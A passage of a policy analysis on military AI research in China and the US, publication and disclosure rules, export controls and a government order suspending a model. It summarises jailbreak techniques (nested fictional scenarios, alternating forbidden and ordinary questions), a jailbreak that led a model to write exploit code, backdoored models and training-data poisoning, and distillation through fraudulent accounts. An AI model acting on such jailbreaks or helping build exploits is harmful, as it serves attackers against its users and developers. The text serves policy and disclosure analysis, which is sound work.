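The PLA studies how the US military uses AI as well as American models themselves. In May 2024, a researcher at the Academy of Military Science published an article on how the Pentagon was organizing, testing and securing generative AI, including a Defense Innovation Unit program to use it on open-source intelligence. Reading about a rival's AI program takes fewer resources than distilling the rival's models, and may be more useful to an army that is still deciding how to use AI.

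### From a paper to a program

Some writers infer from the structure of China's research system that the country has a program for attacking AI. Small Wars Journal (2026) argues that China's policy of military-civil fusion gives civilian AI research a direct route into the PLA, so research on attacking AI isn't confined to universities and is "plausibly underway" for military use. That may well be true, but the same argument would suggest an American program, since the Pentagon also pays universities for AI research through DARPA.

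Cheung goes further and writes that military-civil fusion "dissolves the boundary" between civilian laboratories and the defense establishment. If that were literally true, every Chinese computer science paper would be equally military, and we could learn nothing from an author's affiliation.

A simple calculation shows how little a paper can prove. The numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose 80% of states with a secret program to attack frontier models would publish papers like these, and so would 60% of states without one, because their professors also need publications. Someone who starts out thinking a program is as likely as not, and then sees such a paper, should move to about 57%:

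P(program | paper) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.57

Repeating the calculation for every paper in a review would overstate the probability, because the papers are probably not independent. If a popular subject and pressure to publish produced the first paper, they probably produced many of the rest too, so the sixtieth adds almost no evidence. Treating the papers as independent would put the probability above 90% after eight papers and at almost 100% after 60.

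Publication could even be evidence that a state has no secret program, since a state with one might forbid its researchers to publish. If 40% of states with a program allowed such papers, compared with 60% of states without one, seeing a paper should lower the estimated probability that a state has a program from 50% to 40%.

Much of this literature comes out of ordinary academic life. At the Beijing Institute of Technology, one of the Seven Sons, an information security laboratory holds regular student seminars on attacks against AI. Yuan (2026), *面向LLM Agent的提示注入攻击* (Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents), is a set of slides for a master's student's talk about two existing methods. It opens with notes on past mistakes, such as failing to highlight the key points in yellow. One of its stated aims is to automate such attacks on systems with several parts and several kinds of input, which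 could sound like a weapons project out of context.

Imitation of civilian work explains more of it. The unit's code summarizer had its original at Notre Dame, and several other papers in Cheung's review have close civilian relatives:

- Cui, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Substitute Model Generation for Black-Box Adversarial Attack Based on Knowledge Distillation*, combined several image classifiers into one small copy and used it to attack others. Cheung describes nearly the same procedure in Shi Jiale and colleagues' military-funded study.
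- *Review of watermarking for deep neural networks* (2024), from Fudan University, covers attacks on watermarks as a normal part of research on protecting a model's owner. A PLA paper on such attacks need not be about hiding theft.
- Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Small Model Performance in Educational Classification Tasks through Knowledge Distillation*, used ChatGPT and Llama 3 to train small classifiers for education, much as the North University of China used Claude.

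If a civilian paper uses the same method as a military one, the method can't be evidence of a military purpose. The military paper could still be harmful, because an army may have its own use for a common method.

Defensive intent is the hardest explanation to rule out, because defenders have to practice attacks. The choice of target is weak evidence of intent. A researcher protecting the PLA's own systems would presumably test Chinese models, and TVChain did include one from Alibaba. JailExpert attacked only American models, though Chinese models might well share their weaknesses.

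Military funding would be much stronger evidence of an attack program. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20% of states with such a program would allow publication of a military-funded paper on attacking frontier models, but only 2% of other states would. One such paper would raise a 50% estimate that a state has an attack program to about 91%. The closest real case is Shi Jiale and colleagues' study, which probably attacked image classifiers. Cheung infers from its funding that the PLA wants models good enough to control all military-relevant data and algorithms. But the funded project's title, on data security in "Military Big-Data Collection and Circulation", fits an effort to protect the PLA's own data at least as well.

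It would be surprising if neither China nor the United States had looked for weaknesses in language models, since both have large cyber forces and the PLA openly trains to deceive enemy AI. Few people would put the probability as low as 50% even before reading the papers. The papers are more useful for narrower questions, such as which methods military researchers know and which models they can access.

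A Chinese analyst could apply Jamestown's method to American publications. Through TrojAI, a US intelligence agency paid for language models with hidden backdoors, and a center at West Point published a call to secretly poison adversaries' training data. If the analyst left out TrojAI's defensive purpose, the two would look like parts of the same attack program.

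## What defense laboratories publish and what they withhold

An analyst in Washington or Beijing can study only the papers that the other country's rules allow to be published. Most of those rules are older than ChatGPT, and none of the main ones was written with flaws in AI models in mind.

### American rules

In 1985 President Reagan signed NSDD-189, the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*, in response to fears that the Soviet bloc was collecting American science from universities and laboratories. The one-page directive still made publication the default for federally funded "fundamental research", meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. If national security requires control, the funding agency has to classify the research, and should decide whether to do so before awarding the grant. It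 isn't supposed to ask researchers to withhold results from a study it left unclassified.

The directive's definition is a little circular, since it protects research from restriction if that kind of research isn't usually restricted. A university study of how jailbreaks work would clearly count, but a test of one company's unreleased model might not, because the directive excludes proprietary research and work on products.

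Scientists welcomed the directive, and a comment in Physics Today, *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, called it a milestone. But *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warned of a loophole in the directive and its cover memorandum. One gap is the directive's final clause, which still allows restrictions under other laws. Under the Atomic Energy Act, for example, information about designing nuclear weapons is secret from the start, whoever produces it. That is probably one reason so little of the nuclear agency's work with Anthropic is public.

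The Department of Defense attached the directive to its 2008 memorandum *Contracted Fundamental Research*. The Association of American Universities welcomed it under the headline *DOD Reaffirms that Fundamental Research Results Should be Unrestricted*.

Technical documents that the Pentagon produces or pays for also need a label stating who may receive them. Under the Department of Defense's *Distribution Statements on DoD Technical Information* (2023), the responsible office picks a letter from A to F. DTIC's *Guide to Marking Documents* (2023) gives the wording. Anyone may read a document marked A. Only US government agencies may have one marked B, while C adds their contractors and D limits readers to the Pentagon and its contractors. An unclassified report can therefore still be closed to the public. Searches for American attack studies find only those marked A, which is another reason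 the small number found is weak evidence that few exist.

An office that restricts a document has to give a reason, and one of the permitted reasons is "vulnerability information". DTIC (2018) defined this as non-public information that gives insight into weaknesses of critical infrastructure vital to national security, including the military's own. This would probably include a way to hijack a model that sorts drone footage but not a jailbreak of the public version of ChatGPT, although that is less clear if a military headquarters uses the same model. The definition doesn't mention AI, but the 2023 instruction covers software and data sets, which is broad enough to include attack code and collections of test prompts.

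Offices aren't supposed to withhold information just to avoid embarrassment. The instruction does not authorize them to withhold unclassified evaluations of how well military equipment performs if other rules would allow their release.

Military authors also need clearance. The Department of Defense's *Clearance of DoD Information for Public Release* (2019) lets students and teachers at military schools write papers for class without review, but they must submit anything they want to publish or put in a public library. Reviewers should approve a paper that contains no classified or controlled information, describes official policy accurately and doesn't jeopardize the department's interests, even if the author disagrees with the policy.

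A thesis that compares ChatGPT with DeepSeek on the causes of wars should pass review easily. A reviewer could reject one on how to hijack a chatbot that the Air Force has just bought, on the grounds that it harms the department's "interests". Contractors and Energy Department laboratories such as Los Alamos follow separate rules.

Export law could in principle stop a paper that all these reviewers had approved. American rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, called a "deemed export" when it happens inside the United States. But the rules exclude published information and the results of fundamental research, and Stanford's *Fundamental Research* (2021) explains that NSDD-189 was meant to keep both the research and its results free of deemed-export limits. An American professor can therefore post a new jailbreak online for anyone to read, including the PLA. A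 university can lose the exclusion if it gives a sponsor a veto over its papers, because the exclusion depends on being free to publish.

### Chinese rules

Chinese institutions have to check papers for state secrets before publishing them, and journals commonly ask for a certificate from the author's employer stating that a paper contains none. An attack on an American chatbot reveals little about Chinese weapons, so a paper on one should pass review more easily than a study of flaws in the PLA's own systems. That could make Chinese military research look more focused on American models than it is. But secrecy review can't be the whole explanation. American reviewers presumably have no more objection to papers on attacking Chinese models than Chinese reviewers have to the reverse, yet hardly any have been published.

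Since September 2021, China has required companies to report security flaws in their hardware or software within two days of learning of them. The United States has no such rule. The reports go to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which also oversees the Seven Sons. Researchers generally may not publish a flaw before a fix exists or release tools made for exploiting it. They also may not give an undisclosed flaw to a foreign organization other than the product's maker. Western critics worry that Chinese intelligence agencies see the reports and could use a flaw before anyone has fixed it.

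The 2021 text doesn't mention AI models. It would cover a bug in the software that runs a chatbot, but it is doubtful whether it covers a jailbreak. Researchers at the National University of Defense Technology published JailExpert's code, which suggests that they didn't think the ban on exploit tools applied to them. The ban might also not apply for another reason, such as an exemption for research or for the military. If the text did cover jailbreaks, a Chinese researcher could still report one to OpenAI, but not to an American body that coordinates such reports.

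Foreigners can't read everything that Chinese authors publish. In April 2023 CNKI, the main database of Chinese academic work, cut off many foreign subscribers from theses, conference papers and statistical yearbooks. Press reports linked the change to Beijing's annoyance with American think tanks that were using such material to study the PLA. If foreign researchers count fewer Chinese military papers after 2023, the drop could be due only to this loss of access.

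### Telling the developers first

Security researchers have a standard compromise between publishing a flaw and hiding it, called coordinated disclosure. They tell the maker privately, allow some time for a fix, and then publish. The CERT Coordination Center, part of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, has arranged this for ordinary software since the late 1980s. The institute also helped run the TrojAI backdoor tests.

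The CERT Coordination Center has begun to handle jailbreaks in the same way. In January 2025 it published *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions*, on a jailbreak that relied on questions about a period in history. Its April note, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks*, described two jailbreaks that worked on several companies' chatbots with almost the same wording. One placed a fictional scenario inside another, and the other alternated between forbidden and ordinary questions. Two outside researchers, David Kuzsmar and Jacob Liddle, had reported these two jailbreaks.

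| Company | Told | Notice before publication on April 25 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral, DeepSeek | March 6 | 50 days |
| Meta | March 18 | 38 days |
| X (Grok) | April 8 | 17 days |

The note doesn't explain why Meta and X heard later than the others. It lists Microsoft's Copilot as affected but gives no date for notifying Microsoft.

Only DeepSeek's reply appears in the note. The company thanked the center and described the problem as "a traditional jailbreak attack" rather than a flaw in the system's architecture. The center then recorded DeepSeek as "not affected" by the fictional-scenario jailbreak, although it listed DeepSeek in the same note among the services on which the jailbreak works. The center also claimed that various companies had sent statements and changed their services, but the entries for the other six companies contain no statements, so readers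 can't tell which companies fixed what.

DeepSeek rightly distinguished jailbreaks from ordinary software flaws. A typical bug sits in particular lines of code. The maker can rewrite those lines and release a numbered version, and anyone can check whether the old attack still works. A jailbreak has no faulty line to rewrite because it exploits behavior that the model learned from an enormous amount of text and that is spread over billions of weights. The developer can train the model to refuse the examples in the report or put a filter in front of it, but neither proves that a reworded attack will fail, and the problem may return in the next model.

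By the end of the waiting period, ordinary software has usually been patched, whereas an attack on a model has only become somewhat harder. The center therefore described each method in a few sentences without printing the prompts, and rated both jailbreaks as low in severity on their own. These descriptions are enough for another company to look for the weakness, but they save an attacker only a little work.

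### The cryptography findings

In late 2026 the US government faced a much more dangerous set of findings. These flaws were in encryption rather than in AI models, though AI models had found them. The National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon agency that breaks other countries' codes and protects America's own, wanted a say in what happened next.

Anthropic had published some of its earlier work. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, described an attack on HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and another on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted the next day by Willison (2026), thought the timing could hardly be better. The world is replacing its older encryption with "post-quantum" methods, designed to withstand quantum computers,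 and a weakness in a new method is much easier to deal with if it is found before everyone has adopted it.

Some of the later discoveries affected systems in use. On December 2 the NSA and two civilian offices announced that American AI companies had disclosed such discoveries, which they did not consider an "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA also told operators of classified and military networks to move to post-quantum encryption faster. Paoletto reported in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that the NSA didn't name the affected systems or describe the discoveries.

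Three days later, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies had told the government promptly. They were withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used encryption.

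Even this careful wording hints at where the weaknesses are. The two companies wrote that the post-quantum standards rest on different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses, which points toward the older methods they are replacing. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA issued guidance telling operators to remove several encryption methods it doesn't approve, including some that many websites use. A rival who knows that a weakness exists, and roughly where, has a considerable head start on one who doesn't. But a warning with no details would have been easy to ignore. Google and Mozilla sped up their move to newer encryption after this one, even though it was vague.

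The joint statement doesn't mention a pause in research. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story published by Geo News, quotes two anonymous sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused such research at the NSA's request. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also reports the request, but says it was unclear whether every company had complied. One Reuters source said Anthropic had been in a "holding pattern" since October. The company still published new findings on post-quantum methods on November 30, so the pause evidently didn't stop all publication.

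The NSA had to ask because the Pentagon's ordinary publication rules gave it no power over this work. NSDD-189 covers government-funded research, and the companies were paying for their own. The instruction on distribution statements covers documents that the Pentagon produces or pays for, and it excludes cryptographic information. According to Geo News, the NSA has proposed stricter rules. Under these rules, people in the AI industry would need security clearances for sensitive cryptography, ordinary customers would be less able to look for weaknesses, and the NSA would see significant findings first. Reuters couldn't establish whether these would be formal requirements.

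Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, supports secrecy only for a limited time and purpose. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that researchers should be careful about disclosing discoveries that threaten systems in use, but shouldn't slow down the search for them. People trust an encryption method because many experts have tried to break it and failed. Nobody can assume that mathematics will stay inside one country or a few companies, so a pause wouldn't prevent an adversary from finding the same weakness. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though the argument doesn't depend on that.

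The strongest reason for a pause is the risk of theft. Intelligence officials fear that China could steal the companies' work and use it to make progress on breaking encryption, according to VandeHei. A pause would protect against this if China could get the result only by stealing it, but if Chinese researchers would find it anyway, a pause would mostly delay the defenders. OpenAI and Anthropic both found weaknesses within a few months of each other, which suggests that such discoveries aren't very hard for anyone with a good enough model, though the companies haven't revealed whether they found the same ones.

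How long secrecy can last matters too. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an adversary has a 10% chance each month of finding the weakness alone. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing their own encryption in the first half of 2027. The chance that the adversary gets there within six months is:

1 − 0.9^6 ≈ 0.47

Many organizations will take far longer than that. Over three years the chance is about 98%. On these assumptions, keeping the details secret for a few months is useful, but relying on secrecy for years would be foolish.

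One of the sources told Reuters that the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that by some estimates Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. If both figures are right, the delay equals about two-thirds of the lead in this field. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that encryption is a special case in which the government is right to decide "who sees what when".

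Altman is right that a company shouldn't make this decision alone, but the NSA isn't a neutral judge. Its work includes breaking codes, so a weakness that only it knows about is valuable to it until others fix it. Giving the NSA the first look would be easier to defend if a body with no interest in spying decided how long it could keep a finding secret.

VandeHei also reports that the NSA scrutinizes unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. If so, some of the most important American tests of frontier models go unpublished. This is one journalist's account, and it doesn't name the models.

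### Whether to publish attacks on models

Jailbreaks are easier to find than flaws in encryption, so the case for keeping them secret is weaker. Thousands of people try to get around chatbots' safeguards every day, and an attack that one laboratory withholds may already be on a forum. Publishing it lets every developer train against it, including small ones that a coordinator would overlook. Other researchers can also check the claimed success rate, and a developer that ignored a private report has a reason to act once its customers can read about the problem.

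A published attack can keep working for years. Old open-weight models stay on people's computers, and a method that fails against the newest chatbot may still work on them. Publishing code that automates an attack also helps people who could never have invented it. These risks matter more for a chatbot that can help someone make a pathogen than for one that gives rude answers, so the same publication policy needn't apply to both.

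A laboratory can compromise by publishing the class of attack, the models tested and the results, while sharing the working prompts only with developers and vetted researchers. Outsiders then have to take more on trust, as they already do with joint tests that use secret questions. Full publication after a month or two seems reasonable if the attack works only on a model's public service, where the developer can respond. There may never be a good time to publish prompts that extract weapons information from a model anyone can download.

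Defense laboratories have another reason not to publish an attack, since it can reveal which systems an army uses or what its hackers can do. Their published work is likely to favor attacks that are safe to disclose, which are often the least useful in war.

### Working with military authors

The published attack papers from PLA universities have civilian co-authors, all of them Chinese. The dispute over whether Western universities should work with PLA researchers is older and concerns all of science. In 2018 Joske counted more than 2,500 scientists and engineers the PLA had sent abroad to study since 2007, some of whom had hidden where they came from.

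Supporters of open science can point to the study behind NSDD-189. In 1982, a National Academy of Sciences panel under Dale Corson concluded that much American technology had reached the Soviet Union, but that little of it had come through universities or open scientific communication. The White House added that the problem might grow as universities worked more closely with industry and government. That warning applies well to AI, because universities and companies share many of the same people.

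Collaboration and publication carry different risks. A published paper gives everyone the same information, but a co-author also learns which ideas failed and how to get the code running, and may be able to use a partner's computers or special access to a closed model. A Western university could therefore reasonably refuse to help a PLA team build jailbreaks while still reading, citing and answering the team's papers.

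Journals and conferences have less to gain from turning military authors away. By accepting TVChain, AAAI gave OpenAI and Google a detailed description of an attack on their models, and rejecting the paper wouldn't have undone the research. Peer review does improve an attack and give its authors some prestige, but seeing the attack seems worth that. Exclusion can also backfire. In 2019 the IEEE, a large engineering society, barred employees of the Chinese company Huawei from reviewing papers because of American sanctions. Chinese academics protested, some threatened to stop working with the society, and it dropped the ban within days, after checking with the US government.

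Editors could ask authors to give their real affiliations in every language, name the project that funded the work, and state whether they told the developers before publishing. Checking affiliations would have ruled out "College of Renwu", an opaque English name for a People's Armed Forces College.

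## Consequences for export controls and model release

A government that wants to keep advanced AI away from a rival's armed forces can try to control the chips that train and run models, the models' weights, access to the models that companies host, or the text those models produce. Since January 2025, American officials have tried or proposed all four.

### What each control could have stopped

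The table applies each control to the cases described earlier, assuming that officials enforce it reasonably well.

| Case | Chips | Closed weights | Access to hosted models | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatBIT, built on Llama | No | No | No | No |
| NUDT's jailbreaks of GPT-4 and Gemini | No | No | Partly | No |
| Unit 96941's code summarizer | No | No | Only if the unit queried GPT-3.5 itself | Only if Notre Dame couldn't publish GPT-3.5's answers |
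| Distillation of Claude through fraudulent accounts | No | No | Partly | Partly, through sanctions |
| PLA purchases of systems built on DeepSeek | Perhaps, by slowing DeepSeek | No | Only if DeepSeek relied on distillation | Only if DeepSeek relied on distillation |

Chip controls do little against fine-tuning and small-scale distillation, which need very little hardware. Aiwu's builders had two graphics cards, and Notre Dame trained its code summarizer on one in less than half a day. Chips matter much more for training the large models that armies later download. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis that puts the United States' share of the world's high-end AI computing capacity at about 74% and China's at 14%. It also reports that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023.

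That gap might be wider if the controls were tighter. In January 2026 the Trump administration began reviewing exports of some advanced Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese commercial buyers case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. The next month, a senior official said that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled chips. Chinese laboratories had also rented computing power abroad, and some had physically carried their training data to data centers in Southeast Asia.

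A new rule from the Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS, is meant to stop companies from getting around the chip restrictions through data centers in third countries (BIS, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule took effect on November 19, 2026. It requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. It also adds license requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. The rule may slow the development of DeepSeek's next model, but it can't affect the DeepSeek models that the PLA has already downloaded.

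A control on closed weights wouldn't have prevented any of the five cases, because nobody in them obtained closed weights. Such a control guards against theft, or against a company moving its best model to a badly protected data center overseas. A ban on publishing Llama would have kept ChatBIT's developers from using it, but small Chinese models were already available, and Aiwu's builders preferred one.

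Limits on access would have affected the jailbreak research more. OpenAI and Google don't offer their models in mainland China, so the NUDT researchers presumably used an intermediary or an account registered elsewhere. Better enforcement could have made their work slower and more expensive, though they could still have practiced on Llama.

Outputs are the hardest to control because they are ordinary text that any recipient can copy. Notre Dame, for example, put more than two million of GPT-3.5's answers online for anyone to use. Requiring an export license for each reply would be impractical, so a government has to target the people who collect replies on a large scale.

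### The 2025 rule on weights

The Biden administration published the first American export control on model weights in January 2025, as part of a larger rule on AI chips. The rule created a category called ECCN 4E091 for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that the rule did not cover models whose weights were public.

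The exclusion fits the general principle that American export law doesn't cover published information. But it also meant that a company needing a license to send its weights to a customer in a restricted country could avoid the requirement by publishing them.

The AI Diffusion Rule never took full effect. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would rescind it. It promised a "replacement rule", but Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* noted that the replacement's contents and timing were unknown. Options included a stricter worldwide licensing system, new controls aimed at smuggling hotspots, and separate deals with individual countries.

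### The White House memo on distillation

In 2026 the government turned its attention to model outputs. On April 23 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, issued a memo, *Adversarial Distillation of American AI Models*. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) gives a critical but fairly detailed account of the memo. Kratsios accused organizations based mainly in China of using proxy accounts to copy American models on an industrial scale. He called for companies and the government to share information and coordinate their defenses, and proposed looking for ways to punish those responsible. He also acknowledged that legitimate distillation is essential to AI development.

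The memo created no penalty of its own. The day before, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, along with two bills on chips and chipmaking equipment. The State Department told its diplomats to raise the matter with foreign governments, naming DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

Just Security argues for going much further, in three steps. BIS would first put the three companies on the Entity List, so that American exports to them would require a license, which BIS would refuse by default. The president would then declare a national emergency over the copying. That would allow the government to sanction the individuals involved and the resellers who ran the accounts, and to ban American cloud companies from renting them computers. If the copying continued, the government would cut the companies off from the American financial system.

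Supporters of penalties argue that copiers can replace banned accounts so quickly that they have no reason to stop. But the first step, adding them to the Entity List, might not do much either. BIS listed Zhipu, the company behind the GLM models, in January 2025, and Zhipu has kept releasing new models because the list restricts American sales to the company, not its publications. Just Security also concedes that China could retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths, which the United States can't yet replace.

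### The order against Anthropic

In June 2026 the US government used export controls against a hosted model for the first time. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the order arrived on June 12, three days after the company released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Both use the same underlying model. Fable has stronger safeguards and was available to everyone, while Mythos went only to selected organizations for cyber defense.

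The order barred every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from accessing either model, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The cause was a jailbreak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's first statement had mentioned only "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities", not the exploit code.

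Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Every model it tried could write the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. If that is right, the order denied foreigners a capability they could get from a Chinese company. This is Anthropic's own account, and the company badly wanted its models back. But it named the models it had tested, so a reviewer with the Amazon report could check the claim.

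Anthropic trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often. On June 26, the government let some American organizations use Mythos again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter credited Anthropic with "significant progress" and allowed release to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable was available again the next day.

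### Whether access is an export

The Commerce Department informed one company by letter that it needed a license. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (Egan, 2026) discusses these "is-informed" letters. Such a letter lets the government act in a day without writing a general rule, but other companies can't easily tell what would lead the government to send them one.

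Mayer Brown (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation on exports that might reach foreign military-intelligence organizations. The second would fit a PLA cyber unit well, but the order treated a French student and an Indian bank the same way.

Older export law is based on the assumption that something is transferred, such as a machine shipped across a border or a secret design shown to a foreigner. Tech Policy Press points out that when people abroad use a hosted model, they get access to it while its weights normally stay on American servers.

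An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog doubts that the order fits the existing rules. The government could perhaps control particular answers as technology, since each one clearly goes to a user, but the letter named only the two models. BIS has also previously said that potential access to technology doesn't by itself count as releasing it. The essay suggests that Commerce could in principle have added the models to its list of controlled items instead. That would have been close to reviving the 2025 category for weights.

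The government lifted the order within three weeks, so the dispute may never reach a judge. The order would also be poorly suited for use against a defense institution. Anthropic's rules already excluded users in China, so most of the people who lost access on June 12 were users the company had been willing to serve.

### Judging how bad a jailbreak is

Anthropic argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified withdrawing a model, no company could release any model. It expects that someone will eventually find even a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behavior. Officials therefore need a way to tell serious jailbreaks from trivial ones. Attack success rates don't provide one, because a method can succeed every time and still produce only information that a search engine would return.

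With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic has started drafting a scale with four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including weaker models
- how many different harmful tasks it works for
- how much skill and effort it takes to use
- how easily someone could find it

NUDT's JailExpert shows why all four matter. It would score high on the last three, since it works on many kinds of request, needs about seven queries against GPT-4, and comes with public code. It would score low on the first today, because the models it attacked are far behind the current ones. An official who looked only at its 90% success rate would overreact, but the age of its targets isn't enough reason to dismiss it, because the method could be tried on newer models.

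An obvious weakness of the draft scale is that developers would score flaws in their own products. A body such as the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tested Fable's old and new safeguards, could score them instead.

### Government access before release

On June 2, ten days before the order, President Trump signed an executive order on testing frontier models. It called for a voluntary framework giving the government early access to the most capable models for up to 30 days. Latham & Watkins notes that this period would come before release to "trusted partners", not just before public release. The executive order doesn't define a trusted partner.

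The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but didn't publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), a Lawfare article, lists some of what outsiders still didn't know in October, including which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether a company that joins may share a model with foreign governments. A rule against sharing would make it impossible for allied testers to do work like that of Britain's AI Security Institute, which helped test Fable's safeguards before its launch.

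Conner had made the broader case earlier in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. The June 2 order expressly stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. But on June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government had requested the limited release. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a wide release. When a company asks the government for permission and waits to receive it before releasing a model widely, the process is very similar to licensing.

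Conner believes the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, but objects to doing so in secret and without a law from Congress, because an administration could favor a friendly company or punish a critic. The Center for American Progress is a liberal think tank that opposes Trump on most things, but this argument would apply equally to a president it supported.

Early testing with the government doesn't protect a company from a later order. Anthropic had worked with the US government for weeks on testing Fable, but still lost the model to an order three days after launch. It has since promised the government earlier access to models and safeguards, computing power for government tests, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and its threat reports before publication. Defense and intelligence agencies could therefore learn about attacks on frontier models well before outside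 researchers do.

*Five questions the US government should answer about its secretive frontier AI framework*, published by Tech Policy Press, suggests keeping the test questions classified while publishing the level of computing power or capability that triggers a review. Export rules for chips already use public measures such as processor speed.

Several bills before Congress would put parts of the system into law. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act includes independent audits and security testing for frontier systems. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to report serious incidents to Congress. Conner also mentions the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts to deal with the problem.

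### Why open weights are harder to restrict

None of the American measures described so far stops a company from publishing weights. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls on these models can help only at particular chokepoints. For a government worried about military use, the plausible chokepoints are the chips used to train a model and the moment before its release.

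A restriction on model weights at the moment of release would face a constitutional challenge. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a dispute over export controls on encryption software, an American appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Unlike source code, a file of weights consists of billions of numbers that nobody can read to see what idea they express. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but still recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, concludes that Supreme Court rulings have left the federal government only limited ways to regulate open-weight models.

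American law also has little hold over Chinese developers, who publish many of the best open models. The Chinese government has more control over them. Its commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, covering large models, AI agents and computing clusters, in *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), a joint notice issued on October 16. The public could comment until November 15, but effective immediately, companies had to register before selling such technology abroad or licensing it for use there.

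The notice exempts technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers, so it protects models that can already be downloaded but not necessarily future ones. On October 22, an account linked to China's state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them overseas. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that the same account said the controls wouldn't cover foreigners who use a Chinese model through an app, a website or a programming interface.

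In June the Commerce Department treated use of a hosted model as an export but left published weights alone, whereas China's draft does not cover hosted use but gives officials a say over the transfer of the technology. If Beijing used that power to hold back new open models, it would reduce foreigners' access to them far more than any American rule could, while the PLA would presumably keep its access.

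### Chinese arguments about distillation

Fudan's article also argues against the American campaign. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues formally introduced distillation in 2015, and companies everywhere use it. Stanford's Alpaca and Berkeley's Vicuna, two early American models, were trained on outputs from OpenAI's models, and no diplomatic dispute followed. Anthropic itself agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle claims that it had downloaded about seven million pirated books.

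The article then makes the reverse accusation, against the American company behind the coding tool Cursor. In March 2026 the company launched a model called Composer 2. Developers noticed an internal name that pointed to Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and a Cursor co-founder admitted that Composer 2 was built on it.

The charge of hypocrisy is partly fair, especially about the books, but the Cursor case is a poor comparison because Moonshot had published Kimi's weights for others to build on. Anthropic accuses Moonshot and the other two companies of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to get something Anthropic doesn't offer in China. The article mentions those accounts when describing Anthropic's complaint but never addresses the accusation.

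It is more persuasive on what distillation can't do. A student model learns from its teacher's answers, which don't reveal how to design a model that runs efficiently. DeepSeek's own engineers, for example, had to develop its method for using less memory on long texts. So even if Anthropic could stop all copying, DeepSeek would keep much of what makes its models attractive to a military buyer with limited hardware.

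### Regional bans, identity checks and staged release

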